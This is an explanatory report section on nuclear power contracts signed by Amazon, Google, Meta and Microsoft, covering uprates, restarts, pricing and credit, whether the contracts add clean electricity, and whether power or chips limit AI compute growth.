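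The objection depends on what counts as using the grid. A data centre wired to a reactor might draw little power from the grid on a normal day, but the reactor is connected to the grid, and the data centre may need backup when the reactor stops. The companies disagreed about how much grid service Amazon would use and should pay for.

On 1 November 2024, FERC rejected the increase by two votes to one, citing reliability and the fairness of the costs (Power Magazine, *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load*). The majority found that PJM had not sufficiently justified the changes to the connection agreement (FERC, *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement*, 2024). Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He would have accepted the arrangement and required PJM to report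 regularly on how it worked, including on backup service. FERC issued a further order in 2025, and the case went to a federal appeals court.

Talen and Amazon redesigned the deal before the court ruled. Talen Energy (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would supply 1,920 MW through 2042, with options to extend. Deliveries grow in stages and reach the full amount by 2032. Under the new deal, Susquehanna sends its power to the grid, Talen is Amazon's electricity supplier, and PPL delivers the power and charges for transmission. Talen expected to switch the existing direct connection to this arrangement in spring 2026, while a reactor was shut for refuelling.

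The new contract covers four times as much power as the 480 MW that FERC refused. FERC had blocked one way of connecting the data centre but not the sale of nuclear power to Amazon. Under the redesign, Amazon pays transmission charges, which resolves much of AEP Ohio and Exelon's complaint, and can use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. However, it lost the main advantage of building next to the nuclear plant, which was to depend less on the grid. FERC has since written new rules for co-location.

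Talen Energy expects the steady revenue from its contract with Amazon to reduce its exposure to market prices and its reliance on a federal tax credit for existing reactors. That credit shrinks as a plant's revenue rises and is due to end after 2032, ten years before the contract does.

Meta's contract at Clinton also replaces public support, starting when an Illinois programme that subsidised the plant through customers' bills expires. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told Utility Dive that Meta became interested after the news that Three Mile Island might reopen. Meta asked why such a valuable plant had closed, he said, and concluded that keeping existing plants open was "just as impactful" as finding new sources of energy.

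### Uprates: Google and Constellation

An *uprate* raises the output of an existing reactor, typically with better turbines, steam generators and control systems. On 6 October 2026, Google and Constellation announced the largest uprate deal so far. Under two contracts, Google will buy 890 MW of new capacity for 20 years and 2,700 MW of existing supply for 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). New capacity makes up about a quarter of the 3,590 MW total.

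The 890 MW will come from uprates, which increase the output of existing reactors. Constellation will uprate 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, adding an average of 81 MW at each. It expects to finish the first uprate by 2028, and Corio (2026), Google's head of energy, expects the last to be finished before the end of 2032. Together the uprates will add about as much capacity as a new large reactor, but Constellation can complete them separately, so if one is late, the others can still start on time.

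Constellation is making the investment in the upgrades, which it puts at more than $4.3 billion, although Corio describes Google's role as "financing" them. Google's main contribution is its promise to buy the output. Corio says this gives Constellation the revenue certainty it needs to invest.

The value of that certainty is easy to estimate. To recover an investment in equal yearly amounts over 20 years, the owner must earn:

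*yearly payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁰)*

Here *r* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. For $4.3 billion, the payment is $375 million at 6% and $471 million at 9%. If the new capacity runs 93% of the time, it generates 7.25 million megawatt-hours a year, so the investment costs about $52 per megawatt-hour at 6% and $65 at 9%. A contract that lowers the required return from 9% to 6% would save $13 per megawatt-hour, before counting fuel or interest during construction.

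Several other contracts support uprates. In September, Constellation (2026) announced a 20-year PPA with Amazon that adds 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Google has agreed to support about 96 MW of uprates at two Georgia Power plants. It has also agreed to buy up to half the output of Finland's Loviisa plant, under a contract that also supports extending the reactors' lives to 2050.

*Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) describes a further variation that Constellation now offers. These contracts combine existing reactors with batteries, new generation and demand response (paying customers to use less power at busy times). A buyer could get round-the-clock power from the reactor, while the additions provide extra capacity when the grid is short of power.

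### Restarts: Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold

Three Mile Island Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, stands beside Unit 2, which partly melted down in 1979. Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from Unit 1 for 20 years if Constellation reopened it. Constellation renamed the 835 MW plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and estimated that restarting it would cost $1.6 billion.

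The restart works out at about $1.9 million per megawatt, compared with $4.8 million for Google's uprates. This comparison makes the restart look cheaper than it is, because a reopened reactor needs a full staff and fuel supply, while an uprated one already has most of the staff it needs.

Constellation originally planned to restart the reactor in 2028. The repairs went faster than the paperwork for the grid connection. According to Utility Dive, Constellation at one point did not expect PJM to finish its connection study until early 2028, and hoped for a quicker procedure for projects that were ready to build. By August 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had approved a licence amendment for the fuel, and FERC had granted a waiver. Dominguez now expects the plant to restart in the second half of 2027.

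The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa closed in 2020. Google signed a 25-year agreement in October 2025 to buy most of the 615 MW plant's output, and a local electricity cooperative agreed to take the rest. The owner, NextEra Energy, aimed to reopen the plant in early 2029.

A restart carries less construction risk than a new reactor because the building, the cooling system and the reactor vessel already exist. It still carries more risk than a contract for a running plant, because inspectors may find worn parts and the owner has to hire and train operators before it earns any revenue. The United States also has very few closed reactors in good enough condition to reopen.

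### New reactors: Meta and Amazon

Contracts for new reactors often combine a possible purchase of power with funding for development. The suppliers are mostly young companies whose designs have never run commercially, so a promise to buy their electricity in the 2030s may not give them enough money to pay engineers now.

In January 2026, Meta announced nuclear agreements for up to 6.6 GW with three companies. Its agreement with Vistra covers 2,176 MW from two existing plants in Ohio and 433 MW from uprates (increases in capacity) at those plants and a third in Pennsylvania. The other 4 GW would come from reactors that have not been built yet.

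TerraPower would build up to eight of its Natrium reactors for Meta. Meta is funding early work on the first two, which could provide 690 MW from 2032 at the earliest, and has rights to the energy from up to six more. Oklo plans to build a 1.2 GW group of small reactors in Ohio, and the first phase could be running by 2030. Meta can pay in advance for some of the power, which gives Oklo money for fuel and early development.

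Amazon went further with X-energy by becoming a shareholder, leading a $500 million investment round in October 2024. It is also supporting a plant in Washington state with the public utility Energy Northwest. The first four reactors would produce 320 MW, and Amazon has the right to buy their output. Energy Northwest may add eight more, bringing the total to 960 MW.

The developers are at different stages of licensing. In early 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower permission to build its first Natrium reactor, in Wyoming. In May 2025 the NRC accepted for review the application for X-energy's first project, which is for the chemical company Dow in Texas. The NRC rejected Oklo's first application in 2022 because it lacked information, and in 2025 completed an early check of part of a new one. Approval of a first plant makes the next one easier to approve, but each site needs its own review, and a construction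 permit does not allow a company to run the reactor.

### Purchases, conditions and options

The table lists the main deals as the companies have described them. Where a reactor still needs work, the start date is a target.

| Buyer | Seller and plant | Megawatts | Term | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna | 1,920 | To 2042 | In stages, full by 2032 | Purchase from running plant |
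| Meta | Constellation, Clinton | 1,121 | 20 years | June 2027 | Purchase, includes 30 MW uprate |
| Meta | Vistra, three plants | 2,609 | 20 years | Late 2026 to 2034 | Purchase, includes 433 MW of uprates |
| Google | Constellation, 11 reactors | 890 | 20 years | 2028 to 2032 | Purchase, depends on uprates |
| Google | Constellation, existing fleet | 2,700 | 15 years | — | Purchase from running plants |
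| Microsoft | Constellation, Three Mile Island 1 | 835 | 20 years | Second half of 2027 | Purchase, depends on restart |
| Google | NextEra, Duane Arnold | Most of 615 | 25 years | Early 2029 | Purchase, depends on restart |
| Meta | TerraPower, Natrium | Up to 2,800 | — | 2032 at the earliest | Development funding and rights |
| Meta | Oklo, Ohio | Up to 1,200 | — | 2030 at the earliest | Development funding and prepayment |
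| Amazon | X-energy and Energy Northwest | 320 to 960 | — | 2030s | Investment and right to buy |

The purchases add up to about 10,700 MW, of which nearly 8,000 MW comes from reactors already running. The agreements for new reactors could add almost 5,000 MW, but most of that is capacity the companies hope to build. Headlines often combine the two totals, which counts reactors without a licence the same way as reactors that have run for 40 years.

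A right to buy protects the buyer if other power turns out to be cheaper, but it is worth less to the developer than a duty to pay. A bank can lend against Microsoft's duty to pay for every megawatt-hour from Three Mile Island, but it will lend much less, if anything, against Meta's right to choose later whether it wants a sixth Natrium reactor.

Many announcements also contain a *framework*, which commits the companies to little more than further talks. Google and Constellation will "evaluate opportunities" for new generation and storage, and Talen and Amazon will explore new small reactors in Pennsylvania. These plans may become contracts, but it is too early to count them as capacity.

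Some deals also need a regulator's consent. Oracle has agreed to subscribe to part of the output of NextEra's Point Beach plant in Wisconsin and absorb about $300 million of rising energy costs, if the state commission approves. Foley & Lardner point out that the Meta–Clinton contract avoided some approvals because Clinton sells into a competitive market and Meta is a private buyer.

### What the power costs

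Companies almost never disclose the price in a nuclear contract. In September 2024, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay roughly $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour for power from Three Mile Island. The actual price may also cover capacity and certificates.

Jefferies's estimate looks high next to the cost of the restart. Recovering the $1.6 billion over 20 years at a 6% return adds about $21 to each megawatt-hour. Adding the $40 running cost from the earlier example brings the total to $61. If the estimate is about right, Microsoft is paying Constellation a wide margin over cost, partly for taking the risk that the restart costs more or takes longer than planned.

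Talen told investors it expected about $18 billion of revenue over the life of its Amazon contract. The average price this implies depends on how quickly deliveries grow. If Amazon had taken the full 1,920 MW from the start, the average would be about $66 per megawatt-hour, assuming the plant runs 93% of the time. If it took nothing until 2032, the average would be about $105. The actual average must lie between the two, and a steady increase in deliveries would put it near $80.

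Based on these numbers, power from a reopened plant appears to cost the buyer more than power from one that already runs, but the numbers are too rough to rank individual deals. A buyer may accept a high price for nuclear power because electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI. An H100 and its share of the building draw 1,400 watts at full load, which costs 14 cents an hour at $100 per megawatt-hour. Renting the chip costs a customer several dollars an hour at list prices.

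### Why sellers want buyers with strong credit

The reliability of a 20-year contract depends on the buyer's ability to pay. If a buyer that agreed to pay $90 per megawatt-hour goes bankrupt when the market price is down to $60, the plant's owner can still sell the electricity but earns $30 less per megawatt-hour. For a 100 MW contract, that is about $24 million a year, or $367 million over 15 remaining years, before discounting.

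Buyers are most likely to go bankrupt when it would hurt the seller most. If demand for AI collapsed, wholesale electricity prices would probably fall just as small AI companies went bankrupt, and power plants would have to sell their electricity at the lower prices. Lenders expect the hyperscalers to keep paying, so a contract with one of them can lower a project's interest rate in a way the same contract with a start-up cannot.

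Sellers can protect themselves by asking a financially weaker buyer for collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee. If the plant's owner wants a $200 million guarantee for the 100 MW contract and the bank charges 2% a year, the buyer pays the bank $4 million a year, or about $5 per megawatt-hour. The guarantee may also reduce how much the buyer can borrow for chips. A hyperscaler with strong credit may have to provide little or no collateral, so its total cost for power from the same plant is lower even at the same contract price.

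Contract size also matters, because negotiating a nuclear contract takes lawyers and engineers many months whether it covers 20 MW or 2,000 MW. Sellers therefore have good reason to prefer a few large customers. Walmart's deal shows that companies outside technology can get these contracts, but Walmart is one of the largest companies in the world and has excellent credit. Dominguez said the deal was the first nuclear PPA of its kind with a large retailer.

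Smaller buyers can still sign shorter contracts with an electricity supplier, which buys from many plants and charges for taking on the risk. They can also form a group and share a PPA, although the seller will want to know who pays if one member fails. An AI start-up can rent computing capacity from a hyperscaler, which signs the power contract and recovers the cost through the rent. Each arrangement puts a stronger company between the small buyer and the power plant, and that company will want to be paid for backing the contract with its credit.

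## Whether nuclear contracts add electricity or reassign it

Most of the nuclear power that technology companies have agreed to buy comes from reactors that are already running. If those reactors would have kept running anyway, the contracts change who pays for the electricity and who may claim it, but do not add any to the grid.

### Comparing a contract with its absence

*Additionality* is the extent to which a contract causes electricity supply that would not otherwise exist:

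*additional supply = output with the contract − output without it*

Estimating how much electricity a nuclear contract adds requires a guess about what the plant's owner would have done without it, because meters only record output with the contract in place. Both parties to the contract have reason to exaggerate how much depended on it.

Probabilities are one way to handle the uncertainty. Suppose a 1,000 MW reactor has a 20% chance of closing without a long-term contract and no chance of closing with one. The contract then adds 200 MW on average, although the announced figure will probably be 1,000 MW.

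Although people often use "additional" to mean "new", an old plant is additional if it would otherwise close, as Murphy and Grove (2025) point out in *Carbon Abatement Value of Existing Clean Generators*, a report that Constellation paid for. A new plant may not be additional, because developers might have built it anyway. Texas has more than 41 GW of wind power, which developers built because it was profitable even without extra payment for being clean. A company that buys certificates from another Texan wind farm may therefore add no clean electricity.

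### Clean power on paper

Clean-energy accounting deals instead with who holds the certificates. Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs all year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) per megawatt-hour. Under *location-based* accounting, which uses the mix of plants on the local grid, it is responsible for about 350,000 tonnes. Under *market-based* accounting, its owner can buy nuclear certificates and report zero. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses the location-based method so its estimates reflect physical supply rather than contractual claims.

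Chen, Nematkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation*, call the problem "contract reshuffling". If a hyperscaler that buys 500 MWh from a gas plant swaps suppliers with a city utility that buys 500 MWh from a reactor, the hyperscaler's reported emissions fall and the utility's rise, but both plants generate as much as before. Chen and colleagues prove that no such exchange can meet an additionality requirement, because total clean generation stays the same.

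They also simulated a test grid with 24 nodes and 2,850 MW of ordinary demand, in which a hyperscaler could send some of its AI work to three small data centres beside renewable plants with surplus power. When these sites disclosed their emissions in advance, the emissions attributed to the hyperscaler's work fell by about 17%, but emissions across the whole system fell by less than 0.1%. System emissions fell further when ordinary customers had locked in more of their own supply, which left fewer contracts to exchange. The grid is small and the simulation covers a single period, so the 17% figure can't be used to predict results for real companies, but reshuffling can happen on a grid of any size.

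The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, has been reviewing what should count as clean power. Some participants want the power to be additional, deliverable to the buyer's grid and matched hour by hour to the buyer's demand. Reactors do well on hourly matching, but the additionality requirement is much harder for them to meet.

### New megawatts in each deal

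The table separates capacity that existed when the companies signed from capacity that the seller has to add or reopen.

| Buyer and plant | Total MW | New or reopened MW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island 1 | 835 | 835 | 100% |
| Google, Duane Arnold | Most of 615 | Most of 615 | 100% |
| Google, Constellation's PJM plants | 3,590 | 890 | 25% |
| Meta, three Vistra plants | 2,609 | 433 | 17% |
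| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | 30 | 3% |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon, Vistra | 1,200 | 0 | 0% |

In Vistra (2026), the capacities of Perry (1,268 MW) and Davis-Besse (908 MW) add up to the 2,176 MW of existing power that Meta is buying. For Google, the new share is somewhat larger when weighted by contract length, at about 31% of the total, because the uprate contract lasts 20 years and the other contract lasts 15.

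The case that nuclear contracts add electricity is strongest for restarts. Three Mile Island Unit 1 had been shut for five years when Microsoft signed, and Constellation announced the restart and the contract together. But Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, also had plans to reopen, so another buyer might have revived Three Mile Island a few years later.

There is also a good case that contracts for uprates add electricity, but some uprates might have paid for themselves without one. Constellation needs roughly $52 to $65 per megawatt-hour, before fuel, to recover its investment in the Google uprates. PJM's capacity market now pays a reactor about $14 for each megawatt-hour it generates. If Constellation could count on another $50 from energy sales for 20 years, it would have little need for the Google contract. The contract matters because Constellation can't count on that, but it would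 probably have carried out the cheapest uprates eventually. Corio credits Google with enabling more than 1.5 GW of nuclear capacity through uprates and restarts, which assumes that none of it would have happened otherwise.

Amazon's purchase from Susquehanna mostly reassigns electricity. Talen had announced no plan to close the plant, which already had customers through the wholesale market.

### How much of the American fleet is under contract

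The 94 operating reactors in the United States have a combined capacity of roughly 97 GW. Technology companies have contracts for the following existing capacity:

*1,920 (Susquehanna) + 1,091 (Clinton) + 2,176 (Perry and Davis-Besse) + 2,700 (Constellation's PJM fleet) + 1,200 (Amazon and Vistra) = 9,087 MW*

That is a little over 9% of the fleet. Google's 2,700 MW is the least certain item because Constellation also owns gas-fired plants. If none of Google's supply were nuclear, the share would be about 6.6%.

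Planned uprates and restarts could add another 3,089 MW. The uprates include 190 MW for Amazon at Calvert Cliffs. That and Google's 890 MW make up the "almost 1.1 GW" of expansions in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). If the owners complete all the uprates and restarts, technology companies will have contracts for about 12% of a slightly larger fleet.

It is easy to count the same megawatts twice:

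- Meta's announcement of 6.6 GW in January 2026 already includes the 2,609 MW from Vistra, and Vistra's total includes the uprates.
- Constellation signed contracts in the second quarter of 2026 for about 890 MW of *existing* power, which has nothing to do with Google's 890 MW of *uprates*. Apart from Walmart, the buyers are unnamed, so the sum above leaves these contracts out.
- Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026) lists all 615 MW of Duane Arnold under Google, although a local cooperative will take part of the output.

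The national percentage also understates how much of the available nuclear power is already under contract, because many reactors belong to regulated utilities that must serve their own customers. In PJM, contracts for existing power total 6,796 MW, equal to about 26% of the 26,111 MW of nuclear capacity whose finances PJM's independent market monitor examined.

### Whether the plants would otherwise close

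Sellers argue that an old reactor's survival can't be taken for granted. Since 2012, owners have retired or mothballed 13 American reactors with a total capacity of about 10.2 GW, often because wholesale prices were too low. Clinton's owner planned to close the plant in 2017 after years of losses, but an Illinois law passed in 2016 kept it open, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation, Meta sign 20-year deal to source entire Illinois nuclear plant’s power* (2025). Vistra says the three plants in its own deal with Meta were "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020.

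The strongest evidence for the sellers concerns licences. Davis-Besse's licence expires in 2037, but Vistra should begin delivering the plant's power to Meta in December 2027 under a 20-year contract, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Vistra therefore cannot complete the contract without a renewal, and when it announced the deal, it said it would begin planning for renewals at all three plants. Selling ten years of power beyond the current licence gives Vistra a strong reason to apply for a renewal and to pay for the maintenance.

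Murphy and Grove tried to estimate what would happen without further support. The federal tax credit for existing reactors follows a formula, which in 2023 was:

*credit per MWh = $15 − 0.8 × (revenue per MWh − $25)*

The credit can't exceed $15 per megawatt-hour. A plant that earns $35 per megawatt-hour gets $7, and one that earns $43.75 or more gets nothing. Because real costs are confidential, Murphy and Grove used $43.75 as a stand-in for a typical plant's yearly costs and compared it with six sets of price projections. A typical PJM plant would make a small profit until 2032, when the credit expires, and then its finances would deteriorate sharply. Even in the projections with higher prices, it would lose money in many parts of PJM.

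Their prices came from a model published in early 2024, before PJM's capacity payments rose sharply. Monitoring Analytics' *SOM Section 7* (2025), a presentation by PJM's market monitor, shows the average payment rising from $15,684 per megawatt in 2024 to $115,240 in 2026. For a reactor, that is an increase from about $2 to $14 per megawatt-hour, a large sum for a plant whose costs are between $40 and $50 per megawatt-hour.

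The monitor's figures for 2024 appear to conflict. In one table, the median nuclear unit recovers 140% of the costs its owner could avoid by closing it, and the weaker units recover more than 130%. In another, only 14% of nuclear units fully recover those costs. Whichever table is right, the plants' finances have improved since then.

Most of these plants therefore look very unlikely to close this decade, but they could close in the mid-2030s if power prices fall and Congress doesn't extend the tax credit. A contract with a running plant may add no electricity in its early years but a good deal in its later ones. Even then, not all of the addition can be attributed to the buyer that signed, since another company might have offered similar terms.

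Murphy and Grove also argue that the distinction between old and new plants will soon matter less. They project that demand for carbon-free electricity in PJM will exceed supply around 2035 if voluntary purchases grow by 5% a year, and before 2031 if they grow by 16%. After that, a company that buys power from an old reactor leaves another buyer without clean supply, and that buyer has to pay for new generation. This argument holds only if the other buyer still insists on clean power when it costs more. Murphy and Grove did not model how demand responds to price, and a buyer with a voluntary target can drop it.

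### What meets the new demand

Critics argue that data centres take reliable clean power and leave gas plants to supply everyone else. The environmental group NRDC made this argument in 2024, when Amazon still planned to connect directly to Susquehanna. NRDC's *Data Centers Gobbling Up Existing Nukes Threatens Grid Decarb Goals* estimates that if half the nuclear plants in four regional markets made similar deals, emissions would rise by about 155 million short tons (141 million tonnes) a year until new clean plants replaced their supply to the grid. NRDC viewed Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island more favourably because it reopens a closed plant.

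The sellers' consultants, Murphy and Grove, agree that emissions rise when a grid loses nuclear power. They estimate that retiring a 1,000 MW reactor in PJM would add 4.2 to 6.5 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, because coal and gas plants would replace most of its output. The dispute is whether contracting a reactor's output to a data centre has the same effect as retiring the reactor.

In a simple example, a grid meets 10,000 MW of steady demand with 3,000 MW of nuclear and 7,000 MW of fossil generation. A company then opens a 1,000 MW data centre.

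| Situation | Nuclear (MW) | Fossil (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre opens | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| It opens without a nuclear contract | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| It buys from a reactor that would run anyway | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Its contract pays for a 250 MW uprate, now complete | 3,250 | 7,750 |
| It opens, and a 1,000 MW reactor closes for lack of a contract | 2,000 | 9,000 |

The data centre raises fossil generation by 1,000 MW whether or not its owner buys nuclear power from a plant that would run anyway. NRDC's estimate is therefore best read as the cost of connecting that much new demand. The contract causes that cost only if, without it, the company would not have built the data centre or would have paid for new clean supply. A defender of co-location quoted by Utility Dive concedes the first exception, saying that such deals should not affect reliability more than an ordinary grid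 connection "unless the new load would not otherwise be built or delayed for years".

The evidence is mixed on whether nuclear deals displace new clean supply. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft continued to buy renewable power in 2025, signing contracts for 16,777 MW, about 80% of all corporate purchases, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026). But a lawyer who negotiates power contracts told S&P Global that she had seen a marked increase in fossil-fuel deals and that many new facilities rely on fossil fuels.

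*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) simulates the power system with and without the data centres that companies have announced in the South Atlantic states and Texas. In the simulation, existing coal and gas plants running for more hours supply about 75% of the locally served energy in one region. In the South Atlantic, the new demand adds roughly 70 million tonnes of CO₂ if companies build where they have announced, but only about 10 million if they choose sites where the grid has more spare capacity. The energy part of the wholesale price is also about 7% higher with the announced sites.

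Murphy and Grove modelled a closure instead. They simulated PJM and a neighbouring grid twice, once with the 1,845 MW Dresden plant operating for another 20 years and once with its reactors closing around 2030. Closing them added about 64 million tonnes of CO₂ over two decades, or 3.2 million a year. That is roughly 0.2 tonnes for each megawatt-hour lost, less than half the rate they give for a closure today, because the simulated grid gains renewable plants and batteries over time. A contract that prevents a closure therefore avoids the most emissions in its early years, when high prices also make closure least likely.

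Neither study compares the same data centres with and without a nuclear contract, and recent generation data can't resolve the question either. Coal generation in PJM rose by 19% in 2025 while gas generation fell slightly, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. That is consistent with the critics' argument, but deliveries under most of the big nuclear contracts had not begun. Coal plants' profit margins also grew faster than gas plants' that year, so expensive gas was probably part of the reason for the shift to coal.

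### The years before an uprate arrives

Additional supply may arrive long after the demand it is meant to serve. Google's uprates are due in stages between 2028 and 2032. The gap is longer for Meta's contract with Vistra, which should start covering existing output from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later. Vistra will not complete the uprates until 2034, so in the first years Meta will pay almost entirely for power that the grid already had.

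Suppose Google opens data centres that draw 890 MW at the start of 2028, and Constellation adds the same amount through uprates at an even pace until the end of 2032. The shortfall would average 445 MW over five years, or about 19.5 TWh in total. PJM's marginal plants, the ones that respond when demand changes, emitted an average of 0.53 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, covering the shortfall would emit about 10 million tonnes. If all the uprates came online only at the end of 2032, the total would be 21 million tonnes. The finished uprates would then match most of the data centres' demand, but would not reduce the emissions from the previous five years.

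Other kinds of new supply are also slow. Evolved Energy Research, which models energy systems, reports three-year backlogs for new gas turbines. It expects existing fossil plants to run more because demand is growing faster than clean generation. The restart at Three Mile Island is due in 2027, which is relatively soon.

Constellation's Joe Dominguez cites the delay to argue for contracts with existing plants. According to Nuclear News, he told investors that the data economy will never develop if every data centre has to wait for new power plants. He may be right about the pace of construction, but a contract doesn't create spare electricity in the meantime, so other plants have to run more or other customers have to use less. A buyer could avoid this by expanding its data centres only as fast as the uprates arrive, but it would have to leave chips idle or order them years later than its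 competitors.

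## Whether contracted power decides who gets computing capacity

The companies with the largest nuclear contracts also own much of the world's AI compute. If electricity is scarce enough, the contracts might let them keep building while their competitors have to stop. That argument has four premises:

1. Electricity limits how much new compute companies can install.
2. A contract with a nuclear plant secures that electricity.
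3. There is too little nuclear power for everyone, and nothing else can replace it.
4. Companies that sign early therefore shut later ones out.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 provided about 945 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment. The building also needs power for cooling and electrical losses, so the compute that a contract can support is:

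*compute = contracted megawatts ÷ facility overhead × 945*

The 890 MW of uprates that Google is buying from Constellation would support about 700,000 H100e, assuming an overhead of 1.2. That is about 40% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. However, OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025 alone, while Constellation will finish the uprates in stages between 2028 and 2032.

Newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's power ratings imply about 690 H100e per megawatt for the H100 and 1,210 for the later GB200, so the same 890 MW would support roughly 510,000 H100e with the older chip and 900,000 with the newer one. A company can add compute without using more electricity by replacing its old chips. BloombergNEF analysts suggest doing this while waiting for new sites, according to Bryant (2026) in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. It works best for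 companies that already have large data centres and can afford to replace chips early.

### Electricity's share of the cost

A constant demand of 1 GW uses 8.76 million MWh of electricity a year, which costs $876 million at $100 per MWh. Epoch AI's model estimates the total yearly cost of a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, including the chips and the building, at about $8.5 billion, roughly ten times the cost of that electricity. The estimate ranges from $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years to $13 billion if it lasts three.

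The electricity bill is smaller under the model's own assumptions because the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average. With an overhead of 1.14, the data centre uses about 7.1 million MWh. At $83 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs $590 million, or 7% of the total. At $115, the upper end of the Jefferies estimate for Three Mile Island, electricity would still be only about 9% of the total.

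Delay costs far more, because a finished data centre without power still incurs nearly all its other costs, about $660 million a month. That would cover an extra $93 per megawatt-hour for a whole year. An owner with idle chips would therefore benefit from paying more than double the usual power price for a year to start one month sooner.

Construction costs show a similar imbalance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. A data centre that used all 890 MW from Google's uprates would cost about $33 billion on that basis, compared with the $4.3 billion Constellation expects to spend on the reactors.

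AI companies can therefore outbid most other electricity users. If electricity prices doubled, an AI data centre's costs would rise by 7%, compared with 40% for a factory that spends 40% of its budget on electricity. But AI companies usually can't outbid others for grid connections, because utilities don't normally auction them.

For the same reason, one AI company can't easily exclude another on price. A neocloud that buys the same chips as Google also spends only a small part of its budget on electricity, so it could afford an expensive contract too. Its weaker credit is a bigger obstacle, since the plant's owner may demand costly guarantees. As with gallium in chipmaking, the greater danger is being unable to get electricity at all.

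### Which input is the bottleneck

An input is the bottleneck if adding more of it alone would let companies run more compute. A company with powered buildings for 700,000 H100e but only 500,000 H100e of chips gains nothing from another power contract, because chips are its bottleneck. Power would be the bottleneck if the company had more chips than its buildings could run.

Many people in the industry think power is the main limit on computing capacity. According to the newsletter ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said it is more accurate to call the company short of power than short of chips, because chips sit idle without a building that has electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also ranks electricity as the tightest constraint on American compute.

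Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked 40,000 American generating units for *US Grid Constraints* and estimated how much capacity grid operators can count on from each when demand is high. Solar farms and batteries count for much less than their rated output. By this measure the grid is gaining only about 15 GW a year, while data centres will add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and other customers need more power too. The researchers expect the country's spare capacity to run out by 2027. PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 already fell about 6.5 GW short of its reliability requirement.

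Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate that through 2028, American data centres will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. Bryant quotes the analysts' warning that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them".

Powered sites can be scarce without a shortage of energy. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* attributes the slowdown to the process of connecting data centres and power plants to the grid. The median power plant's wait for a connection has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

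The best-known doubters are at Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), they argue that power will delay data centres by months rather than years. Even if AI needed 100 GW in the United States by 2030, which they consider an aggressive assumption, they think several sources could meet the demand:

- Two of the largest gas turbine manufacturers plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030.
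- Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, enough to supply perhaps 40 GW of data centres.
- The grid has spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centres could cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% at the right times, it could serve about 76 GW of them.

Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in each estimate. The United States provided only about 20% to 40% of the big turbine makers' revenue, and other buyers also want the turbines that stay in the country. Solar power needs land, batteries and usually a grid connection. Nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale. The argument is also more convincing for 2030 than for the next two years, because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that less than 10 GW of gas plants a year will join the grid in 2026 and 2027.

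Others think chips are a tighter constraint than power. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, argue that hyperscalers would install more compute if manufacturers could make enough advanced processors and memory. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their main AI chips to TSMC's N3 generation of manufacturing technology. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot quickly make more because it first has to build cleanrooms.

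Memory is in short supply for a similar reason. High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, and each new AI chip uses more of this memory than the last. The table compares the main shortages.

| Input | Evidence of a shortage | Outlook | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Utilities postpone promised dates from 2027 to 2029 | No clear end | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
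| Gas turbines and large transformers | Delivery takes three to four years, up from about 18 months | More gas plants from 2028 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Advanced processors | TSMC's N3 lines are full | Short until about 2028 | Chiam and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage since late 2025 | Short until at least the end of 2027 | IEA |
| Chip packaging | Tight | Already easing | Chiam and colleagues |

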